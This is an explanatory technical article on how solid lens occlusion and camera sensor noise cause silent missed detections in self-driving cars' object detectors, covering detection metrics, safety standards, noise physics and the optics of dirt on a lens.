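# Solid occlusion and sensor noise as failure modes of camera-based object detection in self-driving cars

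## How a camera-based detector works, and the two faults

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and marking where each one is. In a self-driving car, the objects that matter most are other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. One or more cameras supply the images, often ten or more times a second. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, turns each frame into a list of objects. The software that steers and brakes the car uses that list.

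Two camera faults can cause the network to leave an object off its list of detections. Solid occlusion occurs when something such as mud or tape completely blocks part of the lens. Sensor noise is random variation in the camera's image. With either fault, the network keeps producing lists, usually with no sign that an entry is missing. A wrong or missing output that comes without warning is called a silent failure.

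### From light to an image

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a car's camera into five parts: the lens, the body that houses the electronics, a colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP). The lens projects an image of the street onto the sensor, a silicon chip with millions of light-sensitive cells in a grid. Each cell turns the light that reaches it into electric charge, and a converter turns the charge into a number.

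The cells cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny filters, the Bayer filter, covers them. In every block of two by two cells, two receive green light, one red and one blue. The sensor's raw output therefore has one colour value per pixel, but a colour picture needs three. The ISP estimates the two missing values from the neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. As a result, two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates, and a wrong reading in one cell affects the pixels around it. The ISP also reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result.

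### From an image to a list of objects

The network receives the finished image as a grid of numbers. Its early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger ones such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The network then outputs candidate boxes, often thousands of them. Each box has a class such as "car", a score between 0 and 1, and four numbers that define its rectangle in the image. The score is not guaranteed to be a true probability, so boxes with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

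Most candidate boxes are useless, so the detector discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold, such as 0.5. The remaining boxes still include several for the same car, each a few pixels apart. To remove these duplicates, a procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. Even on a perfect image, when two pedestrians walk close together, the procedure can mistake one pedestrian's box for a duplicate and delete it. Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.

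The remaining list of detections goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. In many designs, other software first merges the list with readings from radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and with the lists from earlier frames. This kind of planner never receives the image. The list omits both a pedestrian with a score of 0.49 and a pedestrian for whom the network proposed no box, and it contains nothing to distinguish the two cases.

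A person who looks at a noisy picture can tell at once that something is wrong. The picture does no harm by itself, but if the detector misses a pedestrian in it, the resulting list of objects is the same as the list for an empty road, so nothing in the list makes the car brake.

### Counting hits and misses

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 90 × 50 = 4,500 square pixels and together cover 5,500, so the IoU is 0.82. With a shift of 20 pixels, it drops to 4,000 / 6,000, or 0.67.

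Whether the second box counts as a hit depends on the benchmark. Ceccarelli and Secci use KITTI, a collection of street images from Karlsruhe with 7,481 labelled frames. Its standard setting for cars requires an overlap of at least 70 per cent. Under that rule, the box with the larger shift counts as a false alarm and the car counts as missed.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. In an invented street scene with five cars, A to E, the detector proposes five boxes. One of them marks a shadow, and none marks car E. The table lists the boxes from the highest score to the lowest and gives the precision and recall after each.

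| Score | What the box marks | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | car B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.75 | a shadow | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | car C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | car D | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps the first four boxes, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. A lower threshold would also keep car D and, on most images, more shadows. Precision and recall vary with the threshold, so benchmarks summarize the whole table in one number, average precision (AP). KITTI uses 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, from 1/40 to 1. AP is the average, over these levels, of the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. Here the best precision is 1.00 for the 16 levels up to a recall of 0.40, 0.80 for the next 16, and zero for the last 8,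 since the detector never finds car E. The AP is (16 × 1.00 + 16 × 0.80) / 40 = 0.72. A real benchmark pools the boxes from all its images and calculates AP once.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all classes. A detector with an AP of 0.72 on cars and 0.50 on pedestrians has an mAP of 0.61, which doesn't show that it performs worse on pedestrians.

AP uses scores only to rank the boxes, so it doesn't change when a camera fault lowers scores without changing their order. Suppose noise lowers the score of car C from 0.60 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector misses C and recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40, but AP stays at 0.72. If the picture is instead free of noise and mud hides car B, recall at the threshold is again 0.40, but AP falls to 0.50. Real noise also changes the order of the boxes, which lowers AP, but the drop can still understate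 the effect on a car that runs with a fixed threshold.

### Solid occlusion and Gaussian noise

Both faults appear in lists made for fault injection, which means putting a known fault into a working system to see how the system responds. One early list comes from *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), which describes a tool for testing simulated cars and labels its camera faults "Gaussian", "S&P", "SolidOcc", "TranspOcc" and "WaterDrop". S&P is salt-and-pepper noise, in which scattered pixels turn black or white, and the next two labels stand for solid and transparent occlusion. The paper doesn't give the size of the occluding patch or the strength of the noise. Its simulated car also had no detector of the kind described above, since one network turned the camera image directly into driving commands, so the results apply less safely to object detection than the fault names do.

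Other fault lists give examples of what these labels might mean on a road. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) simulates mud or snow on the camera with blurred blobs. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of camera fault, including a lens covered by a plastic bag or a sheet of paper, and colour noise from a malfunctioning ISP.

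Both faults have a simple form on a computer. Let x be the value of one pixel, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). Gaussian noise replaces it with

x′ = x + n,

where n is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every pixel gets its own independent n, and the program cuts off results below 0 or above 255. With σ = 25, about two thirds of the pixels move by less than 25 steps. The scene is still there underneath: the average over 100 neighbouring pixels carries only a tenth of the noise of a single one, so a large car stays plain to a human eye.

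For an occlusion, a program picks a region of the image and mixes the pixels inside it with the colour c of the dirt:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αc.

The number α is the opacity. A film of dust or a smear of grease has an α between 0 and 1. This is semi-transparent soiling, listed as "TranspOcc" in the AVFI list. At α = 0.6, a brightness difference of 100 steps between a dark coat and a bright wall shrinks to 40, which is hard to see but still present. In solid occlusion, α = 1 and x drops out of the formula. Every pixel inside the patch then has the value c whether or not a pedestrian stands behind it, and no network can recover the difference from that frame.

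Mud blocks light in front of the lens, while noise arises at the image sensor as the cells collect light and the circuits read them out. The ISP then removes part of the noise. Most tests simulate both faults in software by altering the finished picture, after the ISP has processed it. This makes little difference for a black patch but more for noise, because demosaicing and denoising would have smeared the random values across neighbouring pixels, whereas test noise stays independent from one pixel to the next.

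The two faults also behave differently over time. Noise has a new random pattern in each frame, so a system that combines several frames can average some of it away. A lump of mud blocks the same pixels until it falls off or somebody wipes the lens.

Solid occlusion is easy to confuse with scene occlusion, in which one object in the street hides another, as when a van hides a child who is about to step off the kerb. In scene occlusion, the camera is working properly. Ordinary street images contain many such cases, so detectors routinely train on them. The van also gets a box, and a cautious planner can slow down for whatever may be behind it. A patch of mud over the lens gets no box, so nothing in the detector's list of objects marks the part of the street that the mud hides.

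### Faults, failures and mud

Safety engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what goes wrong in a car's outward-facing sensors, takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a whole system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. For example, a breakdown of noise reduction in the camera's image signal processor (ISP) is a fault. The resulting grainy picture is an error, and so is a list of detected objects that omits a pedestrian. If the car then does not brake for the pedestrian, that is a failure.

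Whether a camera problem is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Ceccarelli and Secci use "failures" where Jha and colleagues use "faults". This is consistent with FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, under which a subsystem in a state of error can be a fault for the system around it.

Mud on the lens does not fit this scheme well. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of ISO 26262, limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A muddy lens causes no such malfunction. The sensor measures the light that reaches it, the ISP processes the signal correctly, and the electronics would pass a self-test.

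A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this sort, which arise from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or the inability of defect-free equipment to do what the situation demands. The standard calls a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency a triggering condition. When mud covers part of the lens, the mud is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the car's inability to perceive the road properly without that part of the view. ISO mentions a sensor blocked by ice as a case that can lead to hazardous behaviour and require the driver to respond.

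The classification affects what engineers do. Under ISO 26262, they try to prevent breakdowns and control the ones that still happen. Under ISO 21448, they look for conditions in which a system behaves dangerously without having broken down. The standard lists injecting possible triggering conditions as one way to test for them.

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by root cause into five categories. Hardware faults such as dead pixels, calibration faults such as a drift in focus, and software faults in the sensor's processing fall mainly under ISO 26262. Environmental faults fall under ISO 21448 and include "window contamination", which covers mud, dirt and insects on the surface in front of the sensor. Synergistic faults combine causes, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses, and fall under both standards. They call all five "faults", as most writing on perception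 does, although mud is not a fault in the strict sense of ISO 26262.

When faults are sorted by cause, similar images can fall into different categories. In one of the review's examples, the lower half of a frame is missing because of data loss. For a detector, this is much like a very large solid occlusion, but the lens is clean and the cause is a software fault. Tape is harder to classify. Tape that blows onto the lens resembles mud, but tape that an owner puts there on purpose may fall outside ISO 21448, which excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

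Noise can fall under either standard. The review lists incomplete noise reduction as a software fault of the ISP, which puts it under ISO 26262. But a working camera also produces a noisy picture on a dark street, and by the review's logic that case falls under ISO 21448, as mud does. The same standard covers a network's failure to detect a pedestrian who is still visible in the noisy picture, because ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to it. The boundary between the two standards is not strict. Possenti and colleagues call their mapping indicative, and ISO's own overview lists the effects of weather and other surroundings under both.

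## Sensor noise: where it comes from and how it makes a detector miss objects

Two pictures of a motionless scene, taken a second apart with the same settings, differ in almost every pixel. Part of this variation comes from the camera's electronics. The rest comes from light itself, so better electronics cannot remove it.

### Photons, heat and electronics

Photons arrive at the sensor at random moments, so a cell that frees 100 electrons on average during an exposure may free 93 in one frame and 108 in the next. This variation is called photon shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the typical fluctuation is the square root of the average count. A count that averages 100 electrons typically fluctuates by about 10, or 10%, and one that averages 10,000 by about 100, or 1%. Bright parts of a picture therefore have more noise in absolute terms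 but less relative to the signal.

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard 1288 for measuring image sensors, also describes noise that depends on the camera. Heat frees electrons in the silicon even in complete darkness. These electrons, known as dark current, build up during the exposure, and their number rises with temperature, roughly exponentially on many sensors. A camera can subtract their average number, but the random variation around that average stays in the picture. The circuits that read out and amplify the charge add read noise, which follows a normal distribution and is equally strong in bright and dark pixels. Finally, the converter rounds each reading to a whole number. This quantisation error has a variance of 1/12 of a squared step, or a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps.

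Variances of independent errors add up, so the total variance of a raw pixel is

σ_y² = K(μ_y − μ_dark) + K²σ_d² + 1/12.

Here μ_y is the pixel's average value, μ_dark is its average value in darkness, and K is the gain, the number of digital steps per electron. The dark noise σ_d, measured in electrons, covers read noise and the fluctuation of the dark current. Only the first term depends on the light, so variance plotted against brightness is a straight line that starts above zero.

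Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) measured the effect in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, using 30 raw pictures of two bananas taken about a second apart with a phone-camera sensor at a fairly high gain (ISO 1250). They calculated each pixel's average and variance over the 30 pictures. The table gives their variances at four levels of brightness, with the standard deviation σ converted to two scales.

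| Average brightness (0 to 1) | Variance | σ on the 0–1 scale | σ on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 3.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.0014 | 0.037 | 9.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.0029 | 0.054 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.049 | 12.5 |

The noise variance rises with brightness until the pixels get close to white. There the sensor cuts off upward fluctuations, so the measured noise shrinks.

At night a camera collects fewer photons. A longer exposure would help, but at 50 km/h a car moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, so nearby objects blur. *CFA Bayer image sequence denoising and demosaicking chain* (2018) describes the same dilemma for photographers, who get blur from a long exposure or a dark picture from a short one, and brightening the dark picture reveals its noise.

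A hypothetical sensor has dark noise of 5 electrons, and by day 10,000 electrons in a pixel give the full brightness of 255. Light from a grey jacket in daylight frees 4,000 electrons in each pixel, for a value of 102. The noise is √(4,000 + 25) ≈ 63 electrons, or 1.6 brightness steps. At dusk the jacket's light frees 40 electrons, and the camera raises the gain a hundredfold to restore the value of 102. The noise falls to √(40 + 25) ≈ 8 electrons, but each electron now counts for 2.55 steps, so the jacket's pixels fluctuate by 21 steps, compared with 1.6 in daylight.

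The gain itself has little effect on the signal-to-noise ratio because it multiplies signal and noise alike. In EMVA's formula for the ratio, it cancels out except for a small quantisation term. High gain and noisy images go together because cameras raise the gain in low light.

Some errors that hardly matter by day also become more important in the dark. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on object detection from raw sensor data, reports that raw values in low light fall within a narrow range. If a pedestrian and the wall behind differ by only two or three brightness steps, rounding becomes a noticeable part of the error. Current models of low-light noise, such as the one in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), also include banding, in which whole rows of pixels become brighter or darker together.

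### What the ISP does to the noise

The noise in one raw pixel is nearly independent of the noise in the next, apart from banding and some electrical coupling between neighbours. But the detector usually receives pixels that the ISP has processed, and almost every processing step changes the noise.

*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces how processing changes the noise in a Canon camera's pictures. Demosaicing spreads each error to neighbouring pixels. White balance, which corrects the tint of the lighting, multiplies the colour channels by factors above one and raises their noise. Gamma correction then brightens dark tones much more than light ones. After this step, noise no longer rises steadily with brightness. JPEG compression then removes some of the noise.

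Gamma correction can reverse the order in the table above, making the dark areas the noisiest in the finished picture. With the common exponent of 1/2.2, a small change at a brightness of 0.025 grows by a factor of about 3.4, while one at 0.70 shrinks to a little over half its size. The noise in the darkest row rises from 3.6 steps to about 12, and the noise at 0.70 falls from 13.7 steps to about 8. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes is likely to be in one of these dark areas.

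Several groups have measured how strongly the ISP correlates noise across pixels and colour channels. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image* (2019) isolated the noise by averaging 20 frames of a still scene at an extreme gain and subtracting the average from a single frame. The correlation between colour channels was about 0.002 in the raw data and about 0.5 in the camera's JPEG picture. *A Review of an Old Dilemma* (2020) reports a test of several demosaicing methods with independent noise of σ = 20. Brightness noise grew, while colour noise became weaker but strongly correlated from pixel to pixel, which appears as soft coloured blotches. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) confirms that the colour noise is coarse and needs stronger filtering than independent noise does.

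Blotches are harder to remove than grain because they resemble real structure. A denoiser tuned to remove them may also remove a distant tail light. Sharpening and clipping also amplify and distort the sensor's output, according to *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022). For reasons like these, some researchers bypass the standard ISP and feed raw data to the detector. *Dark-ISP* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that processed images have lost information and carry compounded noise.

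### The Gaussian test model

Most tests of detectors use the much simpler Gaussian model introduced earlier. On the scale from 0 to 1, it reads

x′ = clip(x + n), with n drawn from N(0, σ²),

where N(0, σ²) stands for the normal distribution and clip for the cut-off at 0 and 1. To convert σ to the 0–255 scale, multiply it by 255. A σ of 0.18 becomes 46 steps, and the σ of 25 steps used as an example earlier is 0.098. Variances need the factor 255², or 65,025. A value of σ without its scale is useless, since noise with σ = 0.18 on the 0–255 scale would mostly vanish when the program rounds the pixels.

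Strong test noise also reduces contrast because of clipping. The program cuts off every negative result, so a black pixel can only get brighter. With σ = 0.18, black areas brighten by 0.07 on average, or 18 steps, and white areas darken by the same amount.

Real noise differs from this model in several ways. Its strength depends on the brightness of the pixel, whereas the test applies the same σ to black tarmac and white sky. Azzari and colleagues point out that the central limit theorem, the usual mathematical justification for the model, supports only the bell-shaped distribution, not equal strength everywhere or independence between pixels. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) likewise finds from data that independent random numbers imitate the noise in raw pictures well enough, but not the noise in finished ones.

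The test also leaves the scene in daylight, whereas heavy noise on a road usually comes with darkness, weak contrast and motion blur. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) uses a more faithful simulation for drone pictures. It undoes the gamma correction, reduces the light, adds shot noise and read noise, and then restores the gamma. It still leaves out the blotches. *ELVIS* (2025), which covers object detection in dark videos, omits them deliberately because each camera's ISP produces its own kind.

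It is hard to tell whether the simple model makes the test harder or easier than real sensor noise would. Its σ of 46 steps is more than three times the strongest noise in the banana pictures, but its noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it averages out easily.

### How much of a pedestrian survives

A short calculation shows whether a noisy picture still contains the object. Imagine a pedestrian who covers N pixels and is brighter than a plain background by an amount c, the contrast. The best possible detector for this case knows the pedestrian's exact shape and position and simply adds up the N pixels. The pedestrian raises the sum by Nc. Independent noise makes the sum fluctuate by σ√N, since the variances add up. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

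Nc / (σ√N) = c√N / σ.

With c = 0.1 and σ = 0.18, the noise in a single pixel is almost twice the contrast. Yet a pedestrian covering 1,000 pixels has a ratio of 0.1 × 31.6 / 0.18 ≈ 17.6, and one covering 60 pixels has a ratio of about 4.3. These sizes correspond roughly to pedestrians 36 and 150 metres away, for a camera that shows a person 1.8 metres tall as 50 pixels high at 36 metres.

A ratio of 4.3 does not guarantee detection, because a real detector has to check many combinations of position and size in each frame. If it checks a million and is allowed about one false alarm per frame, it can accept only sums at least 4.75 standard deviations above the background. It would then almost always find the near pedestrian, but it would find the distant one in only about a third of the frames. With only a thousand combinations to check, it would find the distant pedestrian in almost nine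 out of ten frames.

At this noise level, the image contains ample evidence of the near pedestrian, so a miss is due to the network. Misses of the distant pedestrian are partly due to the image itself, and training can't eliminate all of them when the detector has only a single frame.

These figures generously assume a plain background, even contrast, no clipping and independent noise. A hedge or a brick wall behind the pedestrian would add variation. The assumption of independent noise matters most. If noise of the same σ came in blotches of nine pixels that brighten and darken together, 1,000 pixels would hold only about 111 independent readings. The two ratios would fall to 5.9 and 1.4, so a detector could miss the near pedestrian in a cluttered scene, and the distant one would be nearly undetectable. The conclusion about large objects is therefore most reliable for the artificial noise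 that most tests use. However, a system that correctly aligned ten frames could raise the distant pedestrian's ratio from 4.3 to 13.6.

### Fine filters and fine noise

Noise first disrupts the network's early layers, which respond to edges. The simplest edge filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. At an edge with contrast 0.1 it gives 0.1, but noise of σ = 0.18 in each pixel makes the difference fluctuate by 0.18 × √2 ≈ 0.25, which hides the edge. A coarser filter that compares the averages of two blocks of 10 × 10 pixels fluctuates by only 0.025, so the same edge stands out. Noise therefore does more harm to networks that rely heavily on the finest filters.

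Researchers describe a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients at low frequency to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel at high frequency. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how sensitive image classifiers are to different frequencies. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture and draws no boxes around objects. The researchers used CIFAR-10, which has pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, and ImageNet, which has larger ones. They added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to every test picture, about 32 steps per pixel on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, and measured the error rate at each frequency. Ordinarily trained networks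 were highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest.

To test what networks can do with fine detail alone, the same researchers filtered ImageNet pictures until only high frequencies remained, which left patterns nearly invisible to people. Classifiers trained and tested on these pictures still got more than half of them right. Fine detail evidently helps on clean pictures, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for using it.

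Two further tests indicate that the link is causal. Filtering out high frequencies before images reached the network improved its results on noisy and blurred images but worsened them on images with fog or low contrast. Training networks with added noise likewise made them more robust to high-frequency disturbances and less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. But frequency is only part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the frequency profile of fog, its accuracy in the heaviest simulated fog fell from 74% to 46%.

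All of these results are for classifiers. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still maps frequencies on 32 × 32 pixel images and leaves a systematic analysis of larger images to future work. Many detectors use a classifier's early layers as their first stage, so they likely share this weakness. How strong it is in a network trained on street scenes is still an open question.

### Normalisation with the wrong averages

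Between their filters, many networks have batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a standard range. For each channel, meaning the output of one filter, such a layer computes

output = γ(x − μ) / √(s² + ε) + β,

where μ and s² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training the layer measures μ and s² from the current pictures and keeps a running average. In use, it applies the stored values to every picture. If noise doubles the spread of a channel, the layer still divides by the old spread, and the next layer receives numbers outside the range it trained on.

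Noise can also raise a filter's average response, even though the noise itself averages zero, because many networks replace negative responses with zero. On a flat stretch of road, the response of the simple edge filter from the example above fluctuates around zero by 0.25. With the negative responses set to zero, the average rises to about 0.10, the same as a real edge with contrast 0.1 gives in a clean picture. The following layers therefore receive signals that resemble faint edges all over the road.

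Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from the stored values. They kept the learned weights of trained ImageNet classifiers and replaced only the stored means and variances with values measured on the corrupted pictures. The test pictures had 15 kinds of corruption in four groups, one of which was noise, and each kind had five severity levels. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of the older AlexNet, fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Blending the old values with ones estimated from a single picture lowered it to 71.4. All 25 network designs tested improved, typically by about 10 points. The stored and measured values differed most in early and late layers that reduce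 the resolution.

The size of this repair shows that mismatched averages do real damage, but other results from the same work limit the claim. Networks with group normalisation, which computes new averages for each picture and stores none, scored 72.4, only a little better than the unrepaired ResNet-50, so the stored values cannot be the only problem. For networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the repair had no effect or made results slightly worse. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), from a second group working at the same time, reports a similar benefit from the repair, again for classifiers.

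There is less evidence for detectors. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) describes a driving detector as highly sensitive to these averages, and its tests include noise. It also reports that existing repairs can fail when they must estimate new values from very few pictures, as they must in a moving car.

*Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements on a detector. It simulates cars that share what their cameras see, and corrupts the cameras of only some cars. As the corruption got stronger, the internal features of the affected cars moved steadily away from their training values, with a normalised distance rising from 0.36 on clean pictures to 0.54–0.63 at the highest severity. When each affected car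 used its own current averages, the AP under the heaviest fog rose from 29–37 to 43–59, depending on the design.

Wang and colleagues tested fog, blur, brightness and occlusion, but not noise. In their data, the local variation of the features shrank as the corruption became more severe, whereas noise would presumably increase it at first. Their work is therefore good evidence that averages drift inside a camera-based detector, but only indirect evidence about noise. Their repair did not fix occlusion, because occlusion removes content that new averages cannot restore.

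### Scores that fall and boxes that never form

Weaker edges and distorted features lower a detector's scores. A pedestrian with a score of 0.90 can lose a lot and still clear a threshold of 0.5, but many objects have no such margin. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) shows that YOLOv11, a popular fast detector, gives many distant objects scores between 0.3 and 0.6 on unaltered images, even when its boxes are correct. Some of these scores are already below the threshold, and a slight drop pushes others under it. Distant objects also cover the fewest pixels and have the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

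*ContextShift* (2026) suggests that lowering the score threshold often fails to recover missed objects. The study changed the backgrounds of pictures and recorded the highest score that any matching box gave each object. Scores seldom dropped to middling values, where a lower threshold would have recovered the object. Usually an object either kept a high score or got no matching box at all, and a lower threshold recovered only some of the misses. Because the study changed backgrounds rather than adding noise, it remains uncertain whether noise has the same effect.

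The tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani come closer to sensor noise. They trained three detectors to find people in drone pictures, chose each detector's threshold on clean pictures, and kept it fixed. Then they simulated three levels of low light, with shot noise and read noise that grew relative to the signal. At the darkest level, a dim dusk with 4.5% of the original light, all three detectors found nobody in either of two picture collections. Simulated rain reduced the same detectors' recall by at most 11% on one of these collections.

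mAP also collapsed, and since it does not depend on a chosen threshold, lowering the threshold would not have fixed these detectors. On 300 real night pictures from drones, a detector found 2 of 759 people and failed silently on the rest. Because the experiment combined noise with dimming and a blue tint, it does not show how much of the loss came from noise alone. People also look small in drone pictures, so they resemble distant pedestrians more than near ones.

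Detectors also mostly err by missing objects when test images differ from training images in other ways. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one collection of street images and tested it on another. At its fixed threshold, most of the detector's errors were missed objects.

Noise might also move the boxes, which matters most for small objects. A box of 5 × 12 pixels that shifts sideways by two pixels has an IoU of 0.43 with the true box and fails even a lenient requirement of 0.5, while a box of 20 × 50 pixels with the same shift has an IoU of 0.82. The evidence that noise often moves boxes is mixed, and weaker than the evidence for any other step from noise to a missed object. In the drone tests, the boxes the detector still produced mostly stayed on the person. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests detectors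 that accept free-text descriptions of objects, shows boxes becoming less accurate and several objects merging into one box, but in coarsely pixelated pictures rather than noisy ones.

### A driving network under noise, and faults in combination

*FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports a direct measurement on a driving network. The network is an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cells and labels each one as free or as part of a car, a pedestrian, a road surface and so on. It draws no boxes and needs no step to remove duplicates. Its score is the IoU between predicted and true cells, averaged over the classes and given in per cent.

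On the same 1,000 frames from a collection of real drives, sensor noise lowered the score of a camera network built for driving from 28.9 to 18.2, a loss of 37%. Halving the exposure lowered the score only to 25.2, and doubling the exposure lowered it to 23.4. Que and colleagues do not state how strong the noise was, so the result cannot be compared with tests at a known σ.

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel did more damage than the noise, cutting the score to 13.8. This fits the finding that networks depend on fine detail, which noise obscures and blur removes. Smoothing the picture before detection could therefore well make the results worse, even though a one-pixel blur removes more than two thirds of independent noise.

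The score was 16.8 on real night drives and 30.3 by day. Noise probably contributes to that gap, along with weak contrast and glare from lamps. Each of these may have a different effect alone than when combined with the others.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined combinations of noise factors in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*. They use "noise factor" to mean anything that disturbs the camera's output, including random pixel noise. They identified 30 factors and simulated two that are always possible and independent of each other, an obstruction in front of the camera and distortion by the windscreen. Each factor alone reduced how well neural networks detected objects, but the loss from both together was not the sum of the separate losses.

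Two faults together can cause more misses than the sum of the misses each causes alone, and the confidence threshold is one reason. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, a pedestrian scores 0.70, and each fault lowers the score by 0.15. With either fault alone, the score is 0.55 and the detector reports the pedestrian. With both, the score is 0.40 and the detector misses the pedestrian, although testing each fault separately would have found no misses. Two faults can also cause fewer misses than the sum, because noise cannot add a miss when mud already hides the same pedestrian. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), rain and a vehicle partly blocking a stop sign together delayed the sign's detection until the situation was unsafe. Testing noise on bright, clean images taken through a clear lens is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on noisy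 images taken at night through a dirty one.

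## Solid occlusion: what a covered lens does to the image and to detection

A car's camera focuses on the street many metres ahead, so anything on its lens is far out of focus. A speck of dirt spreads into a wide, faint blur. A lump of mud wider than the lens opening blacks out part of the view and hides every object in that direction.

### The shadow of a speck

NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes a model of this blur that Reg Willson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed to test machine vision with dusty lenses. Each pixel collects light from one point in the street. Light from a distant point arrives as an almost parallel beam that fills the aperture, the opening through which light enters the lens. A speck on the lens blocks part of the beam, and the pixel loses that share of its light. The beams of neighbouring pixels overlap on the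 lens surface, so one speck darkens many pixels a little. The resulting spot has the shape of the aperture, usually a disc, whatever the shape of the speck.

The size of the shadow depends on the diameter s of the dirt, the diameter A of the aperture and the distance d between them. Measured as angles in radians, the widths are roughly

whole shadow = (s + A) / d, and fully dark core = (s − A) / d.

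If the dirt is smaller than the aperture, the second width is negative and there is no dark core.

Suppose a car camera has an aperture of 3 mm and a protective cover 20 mm in front of it. A speck 1 mm across on the cover has a ninth of the aperture's area, so it darkens the image by at most 11%, over a disc about 11 degrees wide. This is unlikely to matter to a detector. A lump 4.75 mm across leaves a completely dark core 5 degrees wide. The image brightens gradually around the core until the shadow ends, at a total width of about 22 degrees.

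The soft edge is A/d wide, so dirt farther from the lens has a sharper outline. The edge measures 8.6 degrees on each side in this example, but 2.9 degrees for a sticker on a windscreen 60 mm in front of the aperture.

Willson compared the model with photographs of a white target taken at apertures of f/11, f/16 and f/22. The computed spots resembled the real ones. The model leaves out the light that dust scatters into the lens, which can make a spot brighter than its surroundings.

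### The compositing formula

The formula for opacity given earlier used a single value for a whole patch. For a soft-edged shadow, each pixel needs its own value:

image = (1 − M) × scene + M × occluder.

M maps each pixel to the fraction of its light that the dirt blocks, from 0 to 1. "Occluder" is the brightness of the dirt itself. In the dark core, M is 1.

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, use a model of the same form. They multiply the scene by the share of light that gets through, 1 − M, and add the light the dirt scatters into the camera. To separate the two parts, they projected shifting checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares sent out no light, so any brightness there came from the dirt. The scattered light depended on the dirt and on the total light reaching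 the lens, but not on what was behind the dirt.

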